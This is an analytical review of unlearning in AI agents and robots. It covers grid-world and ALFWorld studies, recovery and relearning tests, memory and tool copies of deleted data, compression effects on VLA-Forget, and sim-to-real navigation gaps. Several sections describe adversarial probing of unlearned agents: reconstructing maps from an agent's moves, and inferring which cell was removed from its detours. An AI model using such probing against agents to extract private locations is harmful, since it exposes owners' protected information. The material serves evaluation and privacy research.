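Suppose the alarm-clock agent has stopped going to the dresser. Training may have destroyed the habit, or it may only have made other choices more likely, and a little more training would bring it back. An instruction may be stopping the agent from going there. A record of the old run may also remain in a memory file that the agent hasn't read recently. A log of the agent's latest runs would look much the same in all these cases, so researchers need other tests to distinguish them.

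### Reconstructing a map from the agent's moves

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye and colleagues use a test called environment inference, in which an adversary watches the agent and tries to work out the layout of the grid. The adversary knows which situations can occur, which moves are available and what rewards they earn, but not where each move leads. To fill that gap, the adversary runs a genetic algorithm, a search that improves a collection of guesses by selection:

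1. The program generates a set of random maps.
2. It scores each map by how well the map explains the agent's moves. A map scores well if a competent agent would move that way on it.
3. It combines pairs of high-scoring maps into new ones.
4. It makes small random changes, such as altering where a move leads from one cell.
5. It repeats the scoring, combining and changing a fixed number of times, then keeps the best map.

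In one 5×5 grid, the reconstructed map differed from the real one in 12 places before decremental learning and in 20 afterwards. The fall from 50% to 20% of the layout, mentioned earlier, is based on these counts.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many cells a blind guess would get right. If each of the 25 cells were either blocked or clear, tossing a coin would get about half of them right, which is as good as the result before unlearning. A map with only five cells right would then be useful, because reversing every cell would make it 80% accurate. The comparison probably allows more than two possibilities per cell, but Ye and colleagues don't report how accurate guessing would be. They say they chose the algorithm to check the unlearning, not to show what a capable adversary could achieve.

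The algorithm also assumes that the agent moves competently. If unlearning made an agent walk away from the destination at every step, the algorithm would put the destination at the wrong end of the grid, but an adversary who knew that the owner had trained the agent to do badly could look at the opposite end. Ye and colleagues consider such an adversary and argue that the agent's moves are partly random after unlearning and that poisoning further obscures the layout, but they don't report testing this. The drop from 50% to 20% therefore shows that the agent's moves mislead one algorithm, but the network could still contain much of what it learned about the grid.

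### Sending the agent towards the forgotten cell

The adversary in Ye and colleagues' *Secure Forgetting* is more active. It gives the agent tasks in ordinary English and watches what the agent does. To check whether the owner has removed a certain cell, it chooses start and end points so that the best route between them passes through that cell. To check a route, it chooses tasks for which that route is best. To check a whole grid, it sends the agent through different regions and reconstructs the layout from the agent's moves.

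Each test used ten pairs of start and end points, with ten runs per pair. The table gives the range across the three language models, first before unlearning, then after unlearning, and last for a reference agent that had never encountered the target.

| Prompt style | Runs that entered the cell | Runs that followed the route | Share of the map reconstructed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain English | 97–99% / 1–2% / 1–2% | 94–95% / 0–3% / 0–2% | 93–96% / 12–18% / 13–16% |
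| Python code | 96–98% / 5–8% / 1–2% | 94–95% / 4–7% / 0–2% | 95–97% / 28–35% / 14–16% |
| Worked examples | 93–96% / 18–24% / 1–2% | 94–96% / 22–27% / 1–2% | 92–98% / 40–45% / 15–17% |

With plain-English prompts, the agent based on GPT-4o mini entered the forgotten cell in 99% of runs before unlearning and 2% afterwards, compared with 1% for the reference agent. The adversary could reconstruct 96% of the map before unlearning and 18% afterwards, compared with 15% for the reference agent. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method makes the agent act like one trained without the forgotten material.

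The two agents' rates are close, at two visits and one visit in 100 runs (2% and 1%), although the unlearned agent's true rate could be as high as 7%. The results also differed by prompt style. Agents that received worked examples still entered the cell about a fifth of the time and revealed more than 40% of the map, which is good evidence that they had not fully changed their behaviour.

### A reference agent that never heard of the cell

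The weak point is the reference agent. Ye and colleagues kept the forgotten material out of its instructions during both training and testing, so it may have avoided the cell only because nobody had told it that the cell existed. A competent newcomer that could see the cell should enter it in most runs. An unlearned agent that enters it in 2% of runs would be easy to tell apart from such a newcomer.

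Map reconstruction has the same problem. If the reference agent's instructions left out the grid's contents, it had little to guide its moves, so they would reveal little about the layout. The 15% may be roughly what the technique yields from any aimless agent. An agent new to the grid but able to see it would probably reveal more, because it would steer round the real obstacles.

An experimenter could correct the comparison by training the reference agent without the cell and then describing the whole grid to it during the test, including the cell. The current experiment shows that a plain-English instruction works about as well as deleting the cell from the agent's map. Such an instruction is useful for keeping a robot out of a room, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent has lost anything it learned.

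### What avoidance gives away

An adversary can use consistent avoidance to work out which cell the owner removed, and may need very few trips. Suppose the adversary knows that the owner has removed one of 100 cells, but not which one. The adversary picks a cell and sets a task whose best route passes through it. Going by the figures for GPT-4o mini, an ordinary agent would avoid the cell in 1% of runs, and an agent told to forget it would avoid it in 98%. A detour is therefore 98 times as likely if the cell is the forgotten one.

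The odds start at 1 to 99. One detour raises them to 98 to 99, a probability of about 50%. A second detour, on an independent task, raises them to 98² to 99, or about 99%. The calculation assumes that agents normally enter other cells on their best routes equally often, but even much less reliable agents would reveal the secret after a few more trips.

Ye and colleagues describe this danger but don't measure it. They report how often agents visited the cell, but not how often an adversary correctly identified it. An adversary who couldn't tell whether the agent had forgotten the cell or never known it would still learn that the cell is unlike its neighbours. That may be enough to reveal the address of a homeowner who wants it kept secret.

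A retrained agent's weights could similarly reveal its past training. As future work, Shi and Wang suggest a membership inference test for trajectories, which would try to determine whether an agent was trained on a given run. Such a test might compare the probability the agent gives to a recorded run with the probability it gives to similar runs it never trained on. An unusually high probability would suggest that the agent still remembers the run. But GiRPO, their own unlearning method, ranks the recorded run below every real attempt, so an unusually low probability could be just as strong a sign that the agent was trained on it.

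### Bringing the behaviour back

In a recovery test, the experimenter tries to restore the forgotten behaviour, for example by retraining the agent briefly. Work on language models gives good reason to try this. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by retraining models on harmless text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, cited in a survey by Xu and colleagues, examines how easily unlearning can be reversed. This research generally finds that forgotten facts can return after brief retraining, sometimes even when the new text doesn't contain them. Unlearning apparently made the facts harder to reach but left much of the underlying knowledge in the weights.

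A learned route could return in the same way, but neither Shi and Wang nor Ye and colleagues report retraining an unlearned agent to check. Shi and Wang found that a competing instruction weakens a forgetting prompt, but they leave recovery through further training or altered prompts to future work. They still say that trajectory unlearning removes the unwanted sequence "from the model itself", and contrast it with filters that leave unsafe behaviour in the weights, where it can resurface. Without a recovery test, they can't know that their method does better than a filter.

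Their explanation of why GiRPO works is also a reason for caution. They find that a small penalty is enough because the recorded run only has to become less likely than the alternatives. An agent that now prefers the drawer may still have the dresser as its second choice, so a modest change in the weights could reverse the order.

The old run could return without an attacker. An owner who trains the agent on new household tasks will sometimes reward it for going straight to a dresser, which could also restore the old habit in the bedroom. A simple first test would be to give the GiRPO agent more ordinary training on half of the 650 cleaning tasks and measure exact match on the other half. If the old runs returned in that other half, the agent must have kept something that the new training reactivated.

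The obvious recovery test for an agent with fixed weights is to remove the instruction but leave the cleaned memory file unchanged. If the agent starts returning to the forbidden cabinet immediately, and does so more often than an agent that never used it, some record has survived. If it returns only after several episodes, it may have learned about the cabinet again.

### A relearning test for a grid world

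In a grid world, an experimenter could test whether the behaviour is gone by measuring how quickly it returns with practice. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye and colleagues remark that an agent can relearn a forgotten environment by treating it as new. If nothing of the old learning remains, the agent should need as much practice in the grid as one that never trained there.

The difficulty is that an agent retrained without the forgotten grid already does well in it and has almost nothing to learn. Comparing it with a disoriented agent would only show that the disoriented agent needs more practice. The experimenter has to give both agents the same poor start:

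1. Train one agent on all 20 grids, and another on 19 of them.
2. Apply the same unlearning procedure for the twentieth grid to both agents, even though the second has never trained there. Continue until both perform equally badly in it.
3. Let both agents practise in the twentieth grid, and count the episodes each needs to reach its destination in, say, 20 steps on average.
4. Let fresh copies of both agents practise in a completely new grid, to check whether one of them simply learns faster.

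The result could take the form of a saving:

saving = 1 − (episodes needed by the agent that once trained there) / (episodes needed by the agent that never did).

If the first agent needed 100 episodes and the second 400, the saving would be 75%, and the first agent must have kept something useful. A saving near zero would be evidence of real forgetting if the two agents also learned the new grid equally fast. Without that check, unlearning could appear complete because it had damaged the network and slowed all its learning.

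At the speeds that Ye and colleagues report, an experimenter could prepare 20 agents of each kind for this test in only about two and a half hours. Using many agents matters because a single lucky episode can make one agent find the destination much sooner than another.

Even a saving of zero would hold only for the kind of practice the experimenter tried. Retraining on part of the old route, or in a grid with a similar layout, might still bring the rest back.

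### Copies in memory and search results

Retraining tests what remains in the weights, but an agent may have other copies of the same information. Lin and colleagues built the Agent Unlearning Benchmark (AUBench) to test weights, memory and tools together. They tried to make two language models forget ten of the 200 invented authors in the *TOFU* dataset. They then gave the models a memory of stored records, a tool for searching saved web pages, or both.

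The table shows how much the models' answers overlap in wording with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is for forgotten authors, where lower is better, and the second is for retained authors. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained authors. KL minimisation replaces that training with a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers about those authors.

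| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B before unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
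| Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |

When Qwen3-8B worked alone, KL minimisation seemed to cause the most forgetting, with a score of 16.8 on the forgotten authors. When the model had memory and search, the score was 36.9, the highest of the three methods. An owner who tested only the weights would therefore have chosen the method that did worst in the complete agent.

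Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights, but they describe the experiment inconsistently. They say in a diagram caption that the memory and saved web pages contain no record of the forgotten authors, but elsewhere they describe web pages built from the profiles of all 200 authors.

Averaged over the six unlearned models, adding memory raised the score by about 22 points for retained authors but only 4 for forgotten ones, which suggests that the memory contained little about the forgotten authors. If so, it can't have supplied the missing facts. It may have helped the models phrase their answers more like the correct ones, or the retrieved records may have prompted the models to recall facts that were still in their weights. In one example, a model with memory correctly said that a forgotten author's mother was a zoologist, a fact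 it had omitted when it answered without memory.

The tests with search are even less informative. Search lowered the scores for both groups of authors in every case, and Qwen3-8B often returned an empty answer. With both memory and search available, the version trained by KL minimisation used the search tool on 0.5% of questions about forgotten authors, so searching can't explain why its score rose from 30.1 to 36.9. Describing the tool in the prompt may have been enough to change how the model answered.

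Word overlap is also a crude measure of knowledge. In one example, an answer about a different author scored 16.9, so the 16.8 for KL minimisation may be close to the score of a wrong answer. Testing a reference agent that had never learned about the ten authors would settle this. Lin and colleagues describe such an agent as part of the benchmark but report no results for it.

Their formal definition is more demanding than these tests. It scores an agent by the highest recovery rate across every permitted way of questioning it, with or without its memory and tools, so KL minimisation on Qwen3-8B scores at least 36.9, however well the weights do on their own. A household agent should meet the same standard, because removing a route from its weights does little for the owner if the agent can still look it up in the log of the old run.

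### Keeping deleted material from flowing back

The copies can also restore one another, which Wang and colleagues describe as backflow. Suppose an owner uses GiRPO on the alarm-clock agent but forgets to clear its memory file. The agent retrieves the old run, follows it and earns the reward. If the owner later trains the agent on its successful runs, that training puts the route back into the weights.

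Wang and colleagues clean the memory before they change the weights, because otherwise the agent could relearn the material from its memory during the training meant to remove it. They add the deleted records to a list that the program checks at every retrieval, so the agent stops receiving them at once, even before the program has erased all the notes derived from them. When training on the weights starts, the deleted records are no longer in the agent's prompts.

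The list contains only the identifiers of deleted records. If the model still knows a deleted fact, it could write it down again under a new identifier, and the list wouldn't catch it. Cleaning the weights as well is meant to prevent this. Deleted information could still remain in notes that draw on several records. The program keeps such a note if one of its sources is still valid, although Wang and colleagues' formal rule would delete it. For example, the note "clocks are usually on the dresser or in the bedside drawer" could survive because one of the two visits behind it is still in the file.

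Wang and colleagues report that, in tests on medical questions, their method improved privacy by 24.8% and kept accuracy above 90%. The tests covered what a model says about a patient, so they don't show whether the method would stop an agent from repeating a route.

### How little ALFWorld demands of memory

An experimenter could look for such leftovers in ALFWorld, but ordinary runs there hardly test an agent's memory. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 mini a series of 100 or 200 household tasks. The agent saved a summary after each task and retrieved up to five similar summaries before each new task.

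The agent completed an average of 86 out of 100 tasks without any memory and 97.5 with unlimited memory. With only the 50 most recent summaries, half the memory, it completed 96, and the difference from 97.5 is too small to be reliable. An unchanged success rate after an owner deletes some records is therefore weak evidence about the deletion, because the agent can usually manage with the remaining records or with none.

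Old records caused trouble only when Reddy added artificial clutter. For every real summary, the program saved three false ones describing failed attempts at the same task. With unlimited memory, the share of retrieved summaries that were relevant and successful then fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, because the false summaries closely resembled the current task. Similar records could also make a deletion ineffective. A robot that had fetched pills from the same cabinet every day for months would have many nearly identical records, so if its owner deleted one, the next search would return another.

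Memory affects the number of steps more clearly than the success rate. On 50 further tasks in familiar rooms, Reddy's agent took about 21 steps on average without memory and between 9.5 and 12 with it. The agent without memory still completed 39 of the 50 tasks, and its results give a rough idea of how a capable newcomer behaves in ALFWorld. If an agent that has supposedly forgotten a room still needs only ten steps there, it has probably kept a record somewhere.

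## Do the results carry over to real autonomous navigation?

Much of the interest in agent unlearning comes from machines that move among people. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car, a domestic robot and a delivery drone, and they say their treasure grid is useful for simulating "autonomous navigation". Neither they nor Shi and Wang tested a physical machine. Li and colleagues removed an unwanted behaviour from a real robot arm, but the arm only moved a cup and didn't have to navigate.

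### A simulated robot in Gazebo

The closest thing to a navigation test is a short demonstration in *Secure Forgetting*. Ye and colleagues put a mobile robot in a household simulated in Gazebo and gave it tasks such as cleaning and helping elderly people. They present the results as four heatmaps, on which darker areas mark places the robot visited more often.

Before unlearning, the robot takes two main routes from its start to its destination. When told to forget a door in the bottom-left corner, it avoids that door. When told to forget the upper route, it goes another way, and when told to forget the whole house, it moves at random.

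The heatmaps support the claim that the instructions changed where this robot went, but not Ye and colleagues' broader conclusion that their method "remains effective when deployed on realistic platforms". Ye and colleagues don't report how many runs they made, how many tasks the robot completed or whether it hit anything. The route test was also easy, because the robot already used two routes and could avoid the upper one by always taking the other.

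The paper also doesn't explain how the language model gets the robot's position. If Gazebo supplies it, the robot never has to recognise the door it should avoid. The demonstration replaces grid cells with a continuous floor, but it is still a simulation.

### From text to pictures of the same house

ALFWorld allows a more exact comparison because the same tasks exist in text and in a rendered house. Shridhar and colleagues trained agents in text and then ran them in the visual house without further training. An object detector turned each camera image into a sentence for the agent to read, and a planner carried out its commands. In a third test, the agent had perfect object recognition and jumped straight to its chosen destination. The table shows success rates in rooms that were new to the agents.

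| Task type | Text | Visual house, perfect recognition and movement | Visual house |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick and place | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| Examine in light | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| Clean and place | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| Heat and place | 83% | 60% | 16% |
| Cool and place | 91% | 27% | 19% |
| Pick two and place | 65% | 29% | 8% |
| One agent for all six types | 35% | 26% | 10% |

The agent trained on all six task types had a success rate 25 points lower in the visual house than in text. Perfect recognition and movement would have recovered 16 of those points. The other 9 were lost largely because of physical limits that the text version leaves out. On cooling tasks, however, success fell by 64 points even with perfect recognition and movement.

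A drop this large would distort a test of forgetting, because an agent that fails most of its tasks also scores low on exact match. An experimenter who made an agent unlearn a route in text and then tested it only in the visual house could easily mistake poor overall performance for forgetting.

Training in text did help agents in new rooms. With perfect recognition and movement, agents trained in text completed 34.3% of tasks there, compared with 23.1% for agents trained in the visual house. In familiar rooms, the visually trained agents did better, completing 33.6% of tasks compared with 27.1%. Shridhar and colleagues explain that the visually trained agents quickly overfitted to the rooms they knew. A robot that learns through a camera may therefore retain more about particular rooms than a text agent does, so it would have more to forget.

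These agents date from 2020, and current ones are far more capable. *RetroNav* (2026) describes a system that can run on GPT-6 Astra. In GOAT-Bench, a simulated test in which an agent must find a series of things in the same building, the system reached 84.1% of individual goals and completed 40.3% of whole episodes. The size of ALFWorld's gap is therefore out of date, but agents still face the same kinds of difficulty.

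### From simulated to physical navigation

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes an early attempt to measure how well a simulator predicts a physical robot's performance. The researchers made a virtual replica of a real space and ran the same code on simulated agents and a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a given point. They then calculated the correlation between success in simulation and success in the real space. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated scores predict real ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they don't predict them at all.

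With the simulator settings from a public competition that year, the correlation between performance in simulation and on the robot was 0.18, so simulation scores did little to predict which agent would do better on the robot. Adjusting the settings raised the correlation to 0.844. A simulator can therefore be a good guide to real performance, but only after someone has checked it against a robot.

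More recent tests use robots that follow directions in ordinary language, such as "exit the room and continue straight until you reach the sink". Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, ran two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including a library, a café, homes and a garden. Each system attempted 100 tasks once. JanusVLN is a single network that turns images from one forward-facing camera into movements. CLASH chooses intermediate points from a panoramic image, and a separate navigation program steers to them using a laser scanner and a map it builds along the way.

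| | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the robot | 22% | 51% |
| Success on the robot, strict | 17% | 37% |
| Came close to the target at some point | 27% | 67% |
| Collided with something | 51% | 7% |

The usual standard counts any stop within 3 metres of the target as a success. The strict standard also requires the robot to stop where it was told to, for instance outside a door instead of just inside it.

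The drop from simulation to reality is less clear than it looks, because some of the physical tasks were of a different kind. Seventy gave step-by-step directions like those in the simulated test, 20 gave only an intention, such as "I'm feeling tired", and 10 required the robot to go back the way it had come. CLASH succeeded on 35% of the intention tasks and none of the backtracking tasks, which leaves 44 successes among the 70 step-by-step tasks. That is 63%, close to its 66% in simulation. The same calculation gives JanusVLN 15 out of 70, or 21%, so its drop can't be due to the harder instructions.

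Wang, Sheng and colleagues caution that the two systems also differ in their sensors, maps and control programs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. Even so, two systems with similar scores in simulation can perform very differently on a robot. No one has run a comparable check on the grids and text households used to test forgetting.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tested a language-model agent on a four-legged robot, and the agent succeeded in 21 of 31 trials. The researchers designed the trials by hand to probe particular abilities, so this is not an estimate of its general success rate. The agent often reasoned well about what it could see. Most failures involved poor awareness of its own body, not checking the results of its movements, or losing track of space as its view changed. It succeeded in only three of six trials with doorways. A robot with this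 weakness could miss the forbidden door in the Gazebo house without having forgotten it.

### The same place through a different camera

A robot's body and the lighting in a room also affect what the robot can recognise. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, moved existing navigation models into a simulator with realistic physics, where a robot can fall over or get stuck. The models' success rates fell by about a third. Because the original and new environments were both simulated, this measures only part of the difference between simulation and a physical robot.

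One model completed 16.0% of its tasks in new buildings on a humanoid robot but only 4.7% on a four-legged robot, whose camera was about half a metre from the floor. Training on images from the four-legged robot raised its success rate on that robot to 17.0%. Another model, which relies on colour images alone, had a success rate of 22.4% in bright light and 10.0% in dim light. The success rates of models that also measured depth hardly changed.

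Even humanoid robots differ among themselves. In simulations for *HumanoidVLN* (2026), JanusVLN's success rate varied by 18.9 points across four humanoid bodies.

A robot might therefore forget a room as seen from one height or in one kind of light but still recognise it when the height or light changes. If an owner makes a policy forget a bedroom and later installs the policy on a taller robot, the forgetting may not carry over, because the taller robot's images differ from those used for unlearning. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to test in simulation.

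### A model that moves a robot arm

Of the unlearning methods described so far, VLA-Forget is the closest to what a navigating robot would need, because it works on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Ranjan and Polyzou tested it mainly on OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. OpenVLA divides each movement into discrete units, so that a language model can produce movements as it produces words. Some navigation models have a similar structure, but these tests were on robot arms.

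To remove a behaviour, an owner has to supply examples of it and examples of behaviour to keep. The method adds near misses, which resemble the unwanted cases but in which the robot's behaviour should not change. For example, if the robot picks up the red cup when asked for the blue one, the near misses might include scenes in which the red cup is the right choice.

VLA-Forget then changes the model's three parts in turn: first image processing, then the link to language, and finally the upper layers of the language model, which choose the movements. In the first two parts, it selects the layers to change by the score

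φ = ‖g_f‖ / ‖θ‖ × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r)).

Here θ is the layer's weights. The gradients g_f and g_r are the directions of weight change that most increase the model's errors on the unwanted and retained examples, respectively. The score is high if a small change would strongly disrupt the unwanted behaviour and the two directions differ. If the directions are the same, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0, because disrupting one behaviour would also disrupt the other.

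During training, the method lowers the loss

L = L_retain + λ₁ L_feature − λ₂ L_forget − λ₃ L_mismatch.

The first two terms preserve the actions the model should keep and its internal description of images. The minus signs mean that training increases the model's errors on the unwanted examples and moves its answers to them away from the original ones. When forgetting conflicts with preserving, the program removes the conflicting part of the update. If the unwanted behaviour persists, the program lets training change one more layer of the language model.

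Ranjan and Polyzou also tested what happens when an owner compresses the model to fit on a robot's computer. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a limited number of values, which can undo unlearning. For example, 4 bits allow only 16 values, which are about 0.13 apart if they cover the range from −1 to 1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.44 to 0.49, compression would erase the change because both numbers round to 0.47.

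The table shows how often the model did something unsafe or forbidden, along with its task success before compression.

| Method | Task success | Violations, uncompressed | Violations, 8 bits | Violations, 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SSD | 68% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| SalUn | 71% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| NPO | 74% | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

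SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the unwanted examples, and SalUn restricts its updates to such weights. Gradient ascent and VLA-Forget had the same violation rate before compression. After compression to 4 bits, the rate more than tripled for gradient ascent but rose by only three percentage points for VLA-Forget. SalUn's violations fell after compression, which is hard to explain if compression brings unwanted behaviour back.

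VLA-Forget also made the model less accurate at predicting the actions it was supposed to keep. Accuracy fell by 21 points, compared with 23 for NPO and 45 for gradient ascent. Ranjan and Polyzou don't give the task success rate before unlearning, so it is unclear how much of the 22% failure rate was there from the start. On a second model, VLA-Forget reached 75% success with 6% violations, compared with 72% and 9% for NPO. These margins are small, since repeated runs typically differed by one to three points.

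Although some of the data came from real robots, Ranjan and Polyzou leave tests on a real robot to future work. They say VLA-Forget is approximate and doesn't certify erasure. They also leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

### Unlearning in transport

No published test appears to have made a driving system, or a robot that follows directions, forget a place or a route. The closest work concerns travel data. *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (2025) deals with models that estimate and forecast traffic, whose privacy-related or corrupted data may need to be removed. It argues that existing unlearning methods don't suit these models because most of those methods assume a learning problem without constraints. *TraceHiding* (2025) addresses unlearning for mobility data.

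Such work could help someone whose journeys are in a training set. It doesn't show how a car would behave after forgetting a street, because a forecasting model doesn't steer anything. A wrong turn also changes which streets the car's sensors record next, whereas a mistaken forecast has no immediate effect on the model's next observations.

### Recognising a place that should be forgotten

In a grid world, the program records exactly which cell the agent is in, but a robot has to estimate its position from images and other measurements, which change with the light, the weather and the furniture. Wang, Sheng and colleagues note that most navigation tests assume a "frozen world" in which nothing moves during an episode, and that agents trained this way struggle with people, pets and rearranged rooms.

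A robot that relies on recognition can miss a forbidden doorway or mistake a permitted one for it. Suppose it passes 1,000 doorways a day and must avoid one of them. If it recognises the forbidden doorway 95% of the time and mistakes 1% of the others for it, it will enter the forbidden room about once in every 20 visits and refuse about ten permitted doorways a day. The 98% to 99% forgetting rates for cells in the treasure grid don't include either mistake.

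The grid results are more relevant to a robot with a reliable map. Such a robot can look up where it is instead of recognising a door by its appearance, so "don't enter this area" refers to coordinates, as it does in the grid. But position estimates can drift, so the owner would have to extend the forbidden area by a safety margin, which might block a neighbour's entrance.

The damage that unlearning does to similar environments may be worse outside the grids, because identical hotel corridors or terraced houses would have the same effect as the duplication attack, even without an attacker.

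Evidence from real robots also supports the finding that agents do well in places where they never trained. In *One Scan is Enough* (2026), researchers adapted a navigation policy to scanned parts of five environments, then tested the robot only in unscanned parts that the policy had never visited in training. The results suggest that what the policy had learned generalised beyond the scanned parts. A robot that navigates well in a room it was supposed to forget may therefore be using what it learned in a neighbouring room.

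### Maps and logs outside the network

A robot like the one that ran CLASH has a map and a record of the places it has passed, in addition to its network. Even if its owner used a perfect unlearning method on the network, a private address could remain in the map.

*RetroNav* shows how much such a record can contain. When told to find a rug, the agent retrieves a memory of the rug's appearance and the room around it. It then leaves the kitchen by the left-hand doorway and enters the hall, where it checks the rug against its memory. Deleting the entry for the rug might not be enough, because an entry about the hall could still lead the agent there.

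Deleting one copy of what a robot has stored may not change its behaviour. The navigation system in *AnchorVLN* (2026) gives its language model a list of positions the robot has already occupied and an instruction to prefer new ones. When the researchers removed both from the prompt, the robot returned to old positions 27% of the time, compared with 28% before. A separate part of the system still blocked some repeated moves using its own record, and the language model may have ignored the list all along.

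Results for unlearning in the weights are therefore weaker evidence about the privacy of a whole robot than about the privacy of the weights themselves. Lin and colleagues used language models to argue for testing weights, memory and tools together, and their argument applies directly to a robot with a map. Information is also easier to remove from a map than from weights, because an owner can find and delete an entry if its coordinates are known.

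Much current research tries to prevent forgetting. *Lifelong Embodied Navigation Learning* (2026), for example, aims to preserve an agent's old navigation skills while it learns new ones. If such a system preserves skills by practising them again, it could relearn a route that its owner had removed, unless the owner also removed the route from the practice material.

### How similar a route must be

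On a robot, the exact match that Shi and Wang use would be almost useless, because even a short trip takes many commands. The robot in the survey's tests could move forward 25 centimetres or turn 15 degrees at a time, so a 10-metre trip with two right-angled turns takes 52 commands. If the robot had a 98% chance of repeating each command, it would repeat the whole sequence on only about 35% of trips, or 7% if the chance were 95%. A robot that had forgotten nothing would then normally have a very low exact match.

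Identical commands can also produce different paths, because wheels slip and motors respond late. An experimenter therefore needs to compare the paths themselves and decide how far apart two of them may be. *HumanoidVLN* reports a suitable measure, normalised dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths in order and adds up the distances between them. In its usual form, the score is

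exp(−D / (n × d)),

where D is the total distance between the matched points, n is the number of points on the reference path and d is a chosen tolerance. Identical paths score 1.

Whether a new path counts as different from the old one depends on the tolerance. Suppose one new path runs 0.3 metres to the side of the old one, and another runs 1 metre away on the far side of a wall. With a tolerance of 3 metres, their similarity scores are about 0.90 and 0.72, so both look much like the old route. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the scores fall to 0.55 and 0.14, which separates the two corridors but also penalises ordinary drift. A tolerance of 3 metres is common for judging whether a robot has reached its target, but it is too large for judging whether it went past someone's bedroom.

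The robot's stopping position raises the same difficulty. In the survey's tests, 14 of CLASH's 51 successes no longer counted under the strict standard, although the robot had stopped within 3 metres of the target. A robot told to forget a room could stop just outside the door and still be counted as having visited it.

Shi and Wang's large drop in exact match therefore can't be used to predict how a robot would behave. Their broader finding is more likely to carry over, since a robot can also forget one route and still complete its task by another. An experimenter would have to measure how much the robot's path varies before unlearning, as Shi and Wang did with commands. Forgetting a place is easier to score, because the experimenter can check whether the robot crossed a boundary.

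### Random movement among people

Both grid studies by Ye and colleagues treat aimless movement as a sign that an agent has forgotten an environment, and their Gazebo robot also moved at random. In a grid, such movement only wastes steps. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so it can't explore a junction as if for the first time by trying different directions.

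Simulators often hide this danger. Some let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it, according to Wang, Sheng and colleagues, whose own tests ended an episode at a collision. JanusVLN collided in 51% of episodes even though it was designed to navigate well. In the destination grid, unlearning made trips about three times as long. If the same happened to a robot running JanusVLN and its risk per metre stayed the same, it would collide on about 88% of trips (1 − 0.49³). For CLASH, the figure would rise from 7% to about 20%. These calculations leave out the extra risk of moving aimlessly.

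A method's success at making an agent fail in a grid is therefore no reason to use it in a car or a household robot, but the warning from the simulated aircraft landing probably does carry over. An owner could instead have the machine refuse trips into the forgotten area or hand control to a person before it gets there. The machine could also approach the area as a careful newcomer would. Stopping is safe for a robot in a hallway but not always for a car in traffic.

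Wang, Sheng and colleagues recommend that navigating robots have separate collision checks, emergency stops and cautious speed limits. These safeguards can be kept outside the network that is supposed to forget, so an owner can leave them unchanged during unlearning. They may stop an aimless robot from hitting someone, but the robot could still block a corridor.

### The case for starting in a simple world

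If an instruction hardly changes an agent's route even in a world as simple as ALFWorld, the owner has little reason to expect the same instruction to work on a robot that also has to interpret camera images. Gradient ascent left the ALFWorld agent unable to clean, and it also badly damaged the skills that the robot-arm models were meant to keep. Similar damage in such different settings makes the warning about gradient ascent more credible.

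A method can also fail in simulation but work in the real world. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot put glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never succeeded in simulation. This is a particular risk in detailed simulators, where a small error in modelling contact can ruin a precise movement. Grid worlds don't model contact, so a failure there is more likely to be caused by the method itself.

Success in simulation is weaker evidence. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired simulated attempts at handling objects with attempts on a real robot. The outcomes differed in 67 pairs, and in 57 of these the robot succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. Every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation, but comparisons between policies also held on the real robot.

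Other studies of object handling also find that simulation can rank policies more reliably than it predicts their success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than on the robot, but three policies ranked in the same order in both settings on each of the two tasks. With only three policies, the rankings for a task would match by chance one time in six. The evidence in *MolmoSpaces* (2026) is broader, with a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those of 752 real attempts to pick up objects. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) accordingly gives less weight to whether a simulator matches real success rates than to whether it preserves the ranking of policies and the situations in which they fail.

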